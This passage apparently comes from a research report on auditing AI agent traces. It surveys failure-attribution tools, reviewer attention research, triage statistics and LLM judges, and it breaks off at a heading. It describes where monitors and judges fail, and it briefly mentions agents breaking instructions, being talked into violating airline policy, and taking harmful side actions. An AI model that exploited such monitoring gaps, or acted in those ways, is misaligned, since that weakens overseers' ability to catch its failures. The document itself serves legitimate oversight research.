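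Testing one suspicion by rerunning a 66-step run ten times from step 20 takes about 460 new steps, if each rerun also ends at step 66. Somebody also has to decide whether each rerun succeeded. Canale and Soulis had an automatic check for this, but a person who asked for a market analysis would have to read ten of them.

### Which gains would survive hundreds of steps?

None of the experiments with human participants clearly used a trace of several hundred steps, and none mixed failed and successful runs to test whether reviewers could tell them apart.

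| Study | People | Trace length | Did they know of a failure? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel | 12 students and PhD candidates | Not given, but dozens of rounds are typical | Yes, in the bug tasks | Accuracy and workload |
| Yan, Lei and colleagues | 20 users of coding agents | Excerpts | Some questions revealed it | Accuracy and speed |
| Joshi | 10 developers, 10 others | At most ten rounds | Yes | Accuracy, speed and confidence |
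| Epperson and colleagues, finding errors | 6 researchers and graduate students | 71 and 90 messages | Yes, and they had the right answer | Quality of descriptions, preference |
| Epperson and colleagues, steering | 8 researchers and graduate students | 71 or 90 messages | Yes, and they had a list of errors | Success in steering, ratings |
| Sajadi and colleagues | 5 researchers | One sample trace | Not part of the test | Ratings |
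| Bula and colleagues | 10 researchers and developers | No trace | Not applicable | Answers about past work |

For reviewers who have a specific question, faster navigation is the gain most likely to hold for longer traces, and it could grow, because a plain log takes longer to search as it gets longer. Someone reading a 300-step trace without a specific question would see many more summaries and red nodes, most of them irrelevant to the failure.

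AgentStepper's record of code changes should also remain useful in long runs. A reviewer can check a claimed edit at step 250 as easily as one at step 5, without trusting the agent's account of it. For agents that browse the web or write reports, reviewers need an equivalent record, such as a saved copy of each page or draft.

Joshi's large gains from explanations are less likely to carry over to long traces. An explanation of a ten-round run can mention almost everything that happened, but one of a 300-step run has to leave out most of the steps, and the reviewer can't easily tell whether the explanation left out the fault. Links from each claim to the matching step would at least let the reviewer check what the explanation includes.

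Replay should work on long coding runs if developers can copy the environment, but much less well on live websites. Reviewers still have to read the run before they know what to test. Epperson and colleagues' participants, who had runs of 71 and 90 messages, read for about ten minutes before their first edit. At that pace, a reviewer would spend almost 40 minutes reading a 300-message run before having a suspicion to test.

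## Can software point the reviewer to the failing step?

Reading is the slow part of an audit, so a tool that identified the failing step, or a few likely ones, could save reviewers a lot of time. Since 2025, researchers have built more than a dozen such tools and scored them against the steps that human experts blamed. The best tools identify the same step as the experts in about half of short failed runs and about a third of long ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether these tools help a person reading the trace.

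### Three ways to prompt a language model

Along with the Who&When dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking GPT-4o for the decisive step.

The simplest method is to put the task and the whole trace into one prompt. This takes little compute, and the model can use evidence from late in the run, such as the note about the corrected file in the invented travel trace. But the model has to pick one step out of a long text, and the models of the time were bad at that.

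A step-by-step search adds one step to the prompt at a time, asks the model whether that step contains a mistake, and stops at the first yes. The model can concentrate on one step, but it has to judge that step without knowing what happens later. In the travel trace, opening the June file at step 3 looks reasonable and the error message at step 4 looks like a mistake, so the search could easily stop at step 4. The prompt also grows with every step, so the total amount of text the model reads in a search that reaches the end rises roughly with the square of the trace's length.

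Binary search means asking a model whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the trace, then repeating the question on the half it picks. A run of 64 steps takes only six questions. Each prompt is half as long as the one before, so the model reads about twice as much text in total as it would by reading the trace once. One wrong answer ruins the search, though, because the model never sees the discarded half again. In the travel trace, the ignored note and the wrong total are both in the second half, which could lead a model to discard the first half, which contains the June file.

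| Method | Tokens per long run | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17,106 | 13.5% | 3.5% | 53% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 15.3% | 8.8% | 33% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 16.6% | 6.9% | 36% |
| Random guess | None | 19.1% | 4.2% | 12% |

GPT-4o got these accuracy scores without seeing the correct answer to the task. On short runs, which have at most ten steps, all three methods did worse than random guessing. When GPT-4o was given the correct answer, the step-by-step method reached 25.5% on short runs. Later papers usually quote 14.2%, which is that method's average over both kinds of run, with and without the answer. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

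Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. They used the whole trace to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. The combination raised step accuracy on the long runs to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run.

The other well-known score from 2025 is 11%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Deshpande and colleagues' TRAIL dataset. It isn't comparable with step accuracy, because the model has to find every error in a run, and an error counts only if the model gets both its location and its category right. On the runs that answered research questions, Gemini got 55% of the locations right but only 18% of the location-category pairs. On the software runs, it got 24% of the locations and 5% of the pairs. Three of the eight models tested could not process the software runs because the traces were too long.

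### The best scores of late 2026

Newer models do much better with the same simple prompts. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, given the whole trace at once, identified the labelled step in 46% of the short runs and 22% of the long ones. Most of the progress since 2025 therefore came from better models rather than better methods.

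The paper's own method adds another 9 points on the short runs and 7 on the long ones. A model first turns the trace into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and records their inputs and outputs. An edge joins two nodes if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A model then works backwards along the edges, checking the original log before it moves the blame to an earlier node. In the travel trace, edges would connect the June file in step 3 to the sum in step 5 and the answer in step 8. The misspelt column name in step 4 would have no such edge, because no later step reused it.

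The format of the log matters a lot for some models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, the older Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 21% to 48% on the short runs. Opus 5 gained only 2 points, or three runs out of 125. The way researchers laid out the text may therefore explain some of the low scores of 2025.

The table compares the best recent results on Who&When, including two trained methods that the next two sections explain.

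| Source | Method | Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | Whole trace at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 22% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Graph of the trace | Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Jin and colleagues | Trained on labelled failures | Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | 33% |
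| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Trained on unlabelled failures | Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% |

The ranking on long runs is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs. If so, Opus 4.8's 39% represents 11 correct answers, and its true accuracy could plausibly be from 24% to 58%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested on half of the dataset, or 29 long runs. *DAAF* (2026), which mainly aims to connect failures to parts of the system a developer can edit, reports 48% and 26%.

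Software scores much higher on easier material. Jin and colleagues' method, RECAST, reaches 91% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same collection, but a simple word-based classifier can also spot many of the errors planted in that dataset. On the long runs in the original Who&When, where the failures occurred naturally, RECAST finds one failing step in three.

### Training on labelled failures

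AgenTracer is an early example of a model trained specifically to find the decisive step. According to Jin and colleagues, its developers produced labelled failures by replaying failed runs with corrections to find which step mattered, and by injecting faults into runs at known steps. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small, eight-billion-parameter model on these examples, rewarding it for naming the right agent and the right step.

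AgenTracer scored 37% on the short Who&When runs and 21% on the long ones. That is far better than GPT-4o but slightly worse than Opus 5 now does with a plain prompt. These figures come from AgenTracer's developers, who have not released the model. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other methods but could not match the published scores.

RECAST doesn't ask a model for a written answer at all. It runs the trace through Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and records the model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing each step. A second, much smaller network turns these numbers into a score α for every step. Training adjusts this network to reduce

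loss = −log( exp(α*ᵣ*) / Σ exp(α*ₜ*) ),

where *r* is the labelled step and the sum covers all the candidate steps in the run. The loss is small only if the labelled step scores well above the others. (The full method adds two further terms that push the representations of faulty and ordinary steps apart.)

A reviewer could use these scores to rank the steps. On one group of runs from Chen and colleagues' dataset, RECAST ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and in the top five in 78%. But half of those runs have 13 steps or fewer, so five steps are a large part of a typical trace.

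### Training on runs without step labels

Labels are expensive, since experts take about half an hour per run. Successful runs are much easier to collect, and the method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, called OAT, learns only from those. It trains a small network on the hidden states of about 80 successful runs, until the network can reproduce how a good run normally develops. When OAT receives a failed run, it gives each step the score

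*e*(*t*) = ‖*h*(*t*) − *ĥ*(*t*)‖²,

where *h* is the step's actual hidden state and *ĥ* is the one the network expected. A large difference marks the step as unusual.

OAT takes about a second per trace, including the time spent on hidden states, while GPT-5 took 38 seconds on the Who&When runs. The three steps OAT flags include the labelled one in 45% of those runs, compared with 28% for the steps GPT-5 named. However, three random guesses would include it in about 41%, since one random guess hit the label in 14%. OAT's scores do contain some information, because the labelled step outranks another step from the same run 76% of the time. But when Jin and colleagues reran OAT, its top choice was right in 10% of the short runs, against 16% for random guessing.

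A likely reason is that a wrong step is not always unusual. Agents in successful runs often open files whose names match the month, so step 3 of the travel trace would look normal, while the error message in step 4 would stand out.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, learns from failed runs instead, but doesn't need to know where they went wrong. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary. SOAP therefore collects the hidden states of all the steps and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the directions in which they vary. It keeps a band *C* of these directions and measures how strongly a step's hidden state *v* points along them:

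*q*(*v*) = average of (*v* · *V*꜀)² over the directions *V*꜀ in *C*,

*S* = 1 / (*q* + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Decisive errors tend to have a low *q* and therefore a high *S*.

The wrong answer at the end of a run may still score higher than the mistake that led to it. To correct for this, SOAP passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it depends on. It estimates dependence from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the processing of the current one. If *w*(*i*, *t*) is the share of step *t*'s attention that goes to step *i*, then

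*B*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *t*) *S*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*i*, *t*), summed over all later steps *t*,

final score = *S*(*i*) + γ *B*(*i*).

Suppose that in the travel trace, step 3 has a score of 4, the final answer in step 8 has a score of 5, and all other steps have a score of 1. If only steps 5 and 8 draw on step 3, and they do so equally, then *B* for step 3 is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. With γ = 0.6, the final score of step 3 is 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. Step 8 is the last step, so its score stays at 5 and step 3 ranks first.

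Passing scores back raised accuracy on the short runs from 39% to 48%, but added only about one point on the long ones. The choice of directions made a bigger difference. Before passing scores back, accuracy on the short runs was 39% with the chosen band of directions and 12% with all of them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the band using labelled runs, which made up a fifth of the dataset, so SOAP does need a few labels. A team with a new kind of agent would have to label some of its own runs or hope that the old settings carry over.

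### Comparing repeated runs

Spectrum-based fault localization, which compares failing tests with passing ones, also has a version for agents. FAMAS, a method described by Chen and colleagues, repeats a failed task many times and compares the runs. It first converts each log entry to a standard form that records the agent, the action and the state, because two agents rarely word the same action identically.

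Suppose an agent runs the travel task ten times and gets six wrong totals and four right ones. If it relies on the original June file in all six failures and in none of the successes, that action is a likely cause. If it misspells the column name in three of the six failures and two of the four successes, the misspelling is equally common in both groups, so the reviewer can set it aside. The error message would mislead someone reading a single trace, but this comparison would avoid that mistake.

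FAMAS requires money for the extra runs, a task that is safe to repeat, and a way to determine which runs failed. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, there are no successful runs to compare with, and the mistake scores no higher than any other action that occurs in every run. FAMAS is also one of the methods whose published results Chen and colleagues could not reproduce.

### Checking the trace against the agent's instructions

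All of these methods look for the cause of a failure. AgentPex, which Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present, looks for broken rules, so it can also be used on runs that seem to have succeeded. It works in three stages:

1. It converts the trace to a standard format containing the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the messages.
2. A language model extracts rules that the instructions state explicitly, such as which action must come first. It also predicts a plan and a final state for the task.
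3. Further prompts compare the trace with each set of rules, cite the violations and give a score out of 100.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks an airline's agent to find clashing bookings and cancel two of them. The agent cancels the right ones and gets full marks from the benchmark, but 85 from AgentPex. The agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It had also told the customer that the new itinerary "makes more sense", breaking a rule against subjective comments, and it never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

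The missing check could matter to an airline because a cancellation can fail without an error message, but the comment about the itinerary hardly matters. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output alone for this task, and a reviewer who has to click through dozens of trivial violations may stop reading them. The predicted plan can also be wrong, so an agent that found a better approach would appear to have broken a rule.

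AgentPex would probably miss the mistake with the June file, because the instruction to use the corrected version was in a note that the agent opened during the run, not in its original instructions. If the company added a rule that resubmitted files replace the originals, a checker could point to step 3 even if nobody knew the total was wrong. Rules are therefore most useful for mistakes that somebody has seen before.

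### Recording more or rerunning more

Chen and colleagues' *Seeing the Whole Elephant* compares reading a fixed trace with rerunning the agent. A language model, GPT-4o by default, could browse each of 220 failed runs and had the correct result for each. In the rerun condition, it listed up to three suspicious steps and what each should have produced. The software replayed the run up to a suspicious step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and let the agent continue for three steps to see whether its behaviour improved.

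| Evidence available | Right step |
|---|---|
| What the agents wrote, without their inputs or setup | 17% |
| The full trace | 30% |
| The full trace and reruns | 33% |

Recording the agents' inputs and setup helped far more than rerunning the agents. The gain from reruns was about seven of the 220 runs. Without the correct result, the gain was only 1.5 points. The test may underestimate the benefit of reruns, because they stopped after three steps and nobody checked whether the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues kept the reruns short because later steps add random variation, and because many of the failures came from the system's design, which correcting one step wouldn't fix.

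*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) finds a similarly small benefit in ordinary code. Two of the models tested gained 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points when they could run a program while looking for its fault, compared with only reading it. But both were already close to the maximum score, so they had little room to improve.

The position of the error mattered much more for Magentic-One, which also produced the long runs in Who&When. The model found 52% of the errors in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors happen early, often in the plan, so the model did worst where most of the errors were. Reviewers also need the most help with early errors, because a bad plan may look fine until much later, while a late error often contradicts something nearby.

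### Do models hold more information than they express?

Zheng and colleagues' October 2026 study asks whether small open models fail at this task because they lack the information or because they don't use it when they answer. The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a model's hidden state at the end of each step and score how likely the step is to be the faulty one:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*.

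Here *x* is the hidden state after scaling, and *w* and *b* come from training on labelled runs. The probe selects the step with the highest score.

The probes did far better than the models' own answers. When prompted, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short runs, while a probe on its hidden states found it in 48%. The paper calls this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The researchers then tried to close the gap by intervening inside the model. They looked for attention heads that usually attended to the faulty step. Attention heads are small components that each pass information from one part of the text to another. The researchers used a vote among these heads to pick a step, then added a signal for that step to other heads that influence the model's answer. This raised Qwen 7B's score to 30%, without retraining the model or giving it the label for the run it was judging.

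It may be too strong to call this knowledge. A probe learns from labelled examples and the prompted model gets none, so the probe may have learned patterns in the dataset, such as where the labelled step usually falls or which agent usually makes mistakes. The successful intervention is better evidence that the information can affect an answer, although the researchers also used labelled runs to choose the first group of heads. All seven models had at most seven billion parameters. Large commercial models reached similar or better scores with prompts alone, but their hidden states are not public, so it's unclear whether they have the same gap.

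For a reviewer, a model's stated reason may be a poor guide to what software could extract from the model. But a probe's score comes with no reason, and programmers given only a list of suspicious lines often failed to recognize the fault when they reached it.

### What is a correct step worth?

A score of 30% or 50% may understate how useful a tool is. Experts often disagree about the decisive step, so some answers scored as wrong will be defensible. An answer can also help the reviewer without matching the label. For example, it could point to the note in step 6 of the travel trace.

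Some papers therefore count near misses. *CUADebug* (2026), which diagnoses agents that operate a computer, reports both exact matches and answers within two steps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on long runs, GPT-4o, given the whole trace, answered within five steps of the label in 43% of cases and matched it exactly in 4%. But the wider window also raises the score of random guessing. It covers 11 steps, so a random guess, which is exactly right 4.2% of the time, would fall within it up to 46% of the time (somewhat less in practice, because the window often runs past the start or end of the trace). Bakish and colleagues' figure of 84% within three steps has the same problem, because their runs have at most ten steps. A program that always answered "step 4" would be within three steps of every label from 1 to 7.

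Distance is also a crude measure of how helpful a pointer is. The harmless error message in step 4 is one step from the outdated file, so a pointer to it would count as a near miss, even though it would lead the reviewer to investigate the wrong problem.

Tools can be more reliable across many runs than in a single run. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, although they often blamed the wrong agent in individual runs. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve.

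The scores also overstate how well a tool would do in everyday use, because nearly all the tests use only failed runs. *CatchBench* (2026) is one exception, and also scores whether a method can tell failure from success. Most of the methods always name a step, even when the run succeeded. If 100 of 1,000 runs failed and such a tool found the right step in half of the failures, it would produce 50 correct pointers and 950 wrong ones, 900 of them in successful runs. Setting a threshold for flagging steps reduces false alarms but may still leave many. OAT's main experiments used a threshold designed to flag about one in five ordinary steps, or roughly ten false alarms in a successful run of 50 steps.

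### The missing experiment

No known experiment has tested how well people find an agent's mistake with and without one of these pointers. The papers only compare the tools' output with labels. The closest experiment is Joshi's test of written explanations, but those explanations included the root cause, and the runs were short. Older experiments with programmers are a reason not to assume that pointers help. In Parnin and Orso's study, ranked lists sped up only the stronger students, and only on the easier bug.

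A useful experiment would give reviewers the same mix of successful and failed runs with no pointer, one suggested step, or a short ranked list of steps. The pointers should be wrong as often as a real tool's. Researchers would measure how many failures reviewers detect, how many successful runs they reject, how often they find the fault, and how long they take. Researchers should also record reviewers' confidence separately for right and wrong pointers, because a tool that makes people surer of a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than one that only wastes their time. Where possible, researchers should check a diagnosis by correcting the step and rerunning the agent, as well as by comparing it with an expert's label.

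Some invented numbers show why the wrong pointers matter. Suppose reviewers find the fault in 40% of failed runs on their own, in 80% with a right pointer and in 20% with a wrong one. If the tool is right with probability *p*, they will find

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

of the faults. This exceeds 40% only if *p* is above one third, which is about what the best tools achieve on long runs. At the 55% accuracy of the best tool on short runs, reviewers would find 53% of the faults. If wrong pointers did no harm at all, any tool that was sometimes right would help. Nobody has measured how much they mislead people reading agent traces.

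To distinguish 53% from 40% reliably, the experiment would need about 230 judgements of failed runs in each group, or about 115 hours of reading per group at half an hour each. Including successful runs would add to that time, but leaving them out would hide one of the main risks, which is that a reviewer rejects good work because the software pointed to a step that was correct.

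## How can a few reviewers cover thousands of traces?

A company that runs agents all day can produce more traces in a week than its staff could read in a year, so it has to choose which ones a person will read. How well this triage works depends heavily on how rare failures are.

### Ten thousand traces

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. An agent does 10,000 runs, and 1% fail. An automatic filter flags 80% of the failed runs and 5% of the good ones. A reviewer needs 25 minutes per trace, slightly less than the experts who labelled Who&When did.

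| | Failed runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reading the 575 flagged traces takes about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person, compared with almost 4,200 hours for all the traces. The filter is worth having because the flagged traces contain 80 failures, while 575 traces picked at random would contain only about six.

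Even so, 86% of the flags are false, because there are 99 good runs for every failed one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the reading time to 75 hours. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would find ten more failures and add about four hours of reading.

Twenty of the company's 100 failures stay unflagged, and reviewers will also miss some of the 80 they read. In the third Magentic-UI study, people recognized 54% of the wrong results. At that rate, the company would spend 240 hours and find 43 of the 100 failures.

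### What a clean sample proves

The company could also read a random sample, which gives an estimate of the failure rate that doesn't depend on the filter. If a share *p* of all runs fail, the probability that *n* random traces contain no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *n* = 300, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 1%. A team that spends 125 hours reading 300 random traces and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. (This limit is approximately 3/*n*.) To rule out rates above 0.1%, the team would have to read about 3,000 traces and find nothing wrong, which would take 1,250 hours.

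This calculation assumes the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 54%, 300 clean verdicts rule out only failure rates above about 1.8%.

Reviewing a sample of the unflagged traces shows roughly how many failures the filter misses. In the example, a sample of 300 unflagged traces would contain no failures slightly more than half the time. If that happens, the team could conclude that at most about 90 failures remain among the 9,425 unflagged traces. The filter flagged 80 failures, so it might have caught all the failures or fewer than half of them.

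### Rare failures are easier to miss

People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the key experiment. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

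People could miss more targets because they see less well or because they become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers, sensitivity *d*′ and criterion *c*:

detection rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*),

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reviewer with *d*′ = 2 and *c* = 0 detects 84% of failures and wrongly rejects 16% of good runs. If the same reviewer becomes more cautious about rejecting runs and *c* rises to 0.75, the rates fall to 60% and 4%.

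*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' *g* = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The increase in reluctance did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. The true increase is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger ones.

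Immediate feedback on every answer made the shift larger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing. Feedback did help people find silent defects in the coding experiment, but a third of the tasks there had such a defect.

Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback shifted in the opposite direction, counting milder cases as clear examples became rarer. A trace reviewer might similarly start rejecting runs that are merely untidy, so it makes sense to write down what counts as a failure.

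In the example, 14% of the flagged traces are failures, so reviewers see failures more often than they would without the filter. But only 0.2% of the unflagged traces are failures, so reviewers may be least alert when they read the sample of these traces meant to reveal the filter's mistakes. The company could mix that sample with the flagged traces in one queue, without showing reviewers which are which. With 300 unflagged traces added, about 9% of the queue would be failures.

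These experiments are only a rough guide to trace review. Finding a letter or a knife takes seconds, while a reviewer may spend half an hour on a trace and has to reason about what it contains.

### Fading attention and ignored alarms

Attention also tends to decline during a long task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15. Reading one trace takes roughly that long, so a reviewer's attention could be fading before the end of the first trace.

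*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the decline in vigilance doesn't always appear, and traces are more varied than the displays in many of these experiments. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still haven't settled its cause after more than 75 years. Mind wandering probably also contributes to missed rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, concluded that it was the main reason for the misses.

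Motivation can help reviewers stay vigilant. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, keeping motivation constant eliminated the decline in vigilance, but mostly among people who had already practised the task. The prospect of a large loss worked most reliably, but working under that threat would be unpleasant for reviewers.

People who receive many false alarms may also stop responding to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Cry Wolf (2020)* reports that systems that look for intruders in computer networks often have false-alarm rates above 95%, and analysts have to check hundreds or thousands of these alarms.

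In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed almost 1.3 million reminders that a medical records system showed to 112 clinicians, such as reminders to offer a patient a vaccine. The median clinician accepted 19% of them. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

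The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time. But Ancker and colleagues mention another study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss many reminders. Still, it suggests that a team should group flags that share a cause. If one broken search tool spoils 200 runs, reviewers should see one item with 200 examples.

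### Planted failures, breaks and second readers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Among other remedies, they recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise the work without AI, and reward careful checking rather than volume. They also recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They suggest that employers could watch for warning signs, such as reviews that become shorter while approval rates stay the same.

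This position paper borrows most of its evidence from other fields, and its authors didn't test any of the remedies on people who review agents. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve the measurements instead of the reviews.

One proposal, planting known errors in an agent's work, has fairly good experimental support. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a letter among similar letters, and the researchers inserted extra images that contained a target and gave feedback after each one. In one experiment with 32 people, the planted targets raised the detection rate for real targets from 68% to 76%, without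 a significant increase in false alarms.

However, in an experiment with two kinds of target, planting only one kind didn't help people find the other. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's gaze to similar shapes and didn't make them search more thoroughly. A team that plants only invented facts may therefore get better at spotting them but still miss outdated files.

Planting failures also takes a lot of reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues added one planted target for every three real images in that experiment. At this ratio, the team in the example would read 192 more traces, which would take 80 hours. Planting fewer failures would still help the team estimate how many failures its reviewers miss, if the planted failures are about as hard to notice as real ones.

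Many other remedies have failed in visual search. Becker and colleagues list several, including forced delays and showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

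The evidence on having two people search is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening. If two reviewers each noticed 54% of failures independently, together they would notice 79%, but this would take twice the total reading time. The real gain would probably be smaller because nearly everyone misses some mistakes. For example, only 10% of programmers rejected the wrong assertion about repeated list items.

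### A working pipeline

A practical review process has four stages:

1. Define the kinds of failure to look for, and write a test for each.
2. Scan every trace with simple rules and LLM judges, which are language models that apply the written tests.
3. Have people check the flagged traces and a random sample of the rest.
4. Correct the estimated failure rate for the judges' mistakes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They recommend starting with a broad question, reading some traces, and narrowing the question until it becomes a set of conditions that a judge can apply. The team should then compare the judge's decisions with people's on traces that weren't used to write those conditions.

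Which of the judge's mistakes matter depends on what the team is using it for. A team looking for agents that delete databases can tolerate false alarms, because real cases are rare and easy to confirm. A team measuring how often agents ignore instructions needs to know how many cases the judge misses and how many it wrongly flags.

Rules take little compute and don't depend on a model's judgement. In the invented travel trace, the agent listed a file called "June corrected" but never opened it. A rule that flags every run in which an agent ignores a file with "corrected" in its name could find this failure without anyone knowing the right total, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

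### Half of the airline tasks were flawed

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent can look up and change bookings but must follow a written policy. The benchmark's usual measure, pass^5, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 33%.

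The researchers looked at runs from 13 models. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which better models did worse, because these patterns suggested that something was wrong with the tasks. They wrote down their suspicions as conditions, then asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each failed run deserved to fail. Finally, they checked all 50 tasks by hand.

They found errors in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

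These averages imply a pass^5 of under 2% on the flawed tasks, as one would expect if the tasks were nearly impossible to pass. But the researchers had also used low success rates to decide where to look, so some of the increase could come from removing tasks that were merely hard. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same benchmark and flagged 20 of the 25 tasks, so most of the errors are probably real.

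GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but the traces also showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy as they were to talk Gemini 2.5 Flash into it.

### How good are the judges?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of judges with experts on web-browsing tasks. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on tasks such as shopping and updating work schedules. When a second expert labelled some of the runs, the two experts agreed on success 89% of the time. The researchers then tested 12 judges against the experts' labels.

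None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one approved had failed. GPT-4o came closest, at 69.8%, and it approved 83% of the successful runs. The benchmarks' own automatic checks were more precise, at 84%, but approved only 56% of the successful runs. One check rejected a correct answer about the nearest national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of only the park's name.

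A team that uses such a judge as a filter needs to know how many failures it flags. If we assume that 30% of the runs succeeded, GPT-4o flagged about 85% of the failed runs and 17% of the successful ones. At these rates, it would flag about 1,770 of the 10,000 traces in the example, almost 1,700 of them by mistake. Reading all the flagged traces would take about 740 hours.

Judges did much worse when Lù and colleagues asked them about a rarer problem, whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have harmful side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported such an action, it was right only about 7% of the time. More information didn't necessarily help either, since GPT-4o mini judged success less precisely with a screenshot and a text description of the page than with the screenshot alone.

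Newer judges are better in some settings. The table compares three attempts to find flawed airline tasks with the judgement of Kirgis and colleagues.

| Checked by | Tasks flagged | Flags that were right | Flawed tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |

Sonnet agreed with the researchers on 40 of the 50 tasks, and Amazon's team agreed with them on 41. A judge that finds nearly every flawed task is a useful filter, even if it adds some extra reading. But the researchers checked the tasks after seeing the models' answers, which may have influenced them. Also, half of the tasks were flawed, and if flaws were rare, a much larger share of the flags would be false.

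Judges can do far worse in everyday use than on benchmarks. *Catching One in Five (2026)* reports that a judge checking agents that handle transactions caught only about one in five failure patterns. A judge's benchmark score may not apply to a team's own agents, so the team has to measure the judge on its own traces.

### When the judge believes the agent

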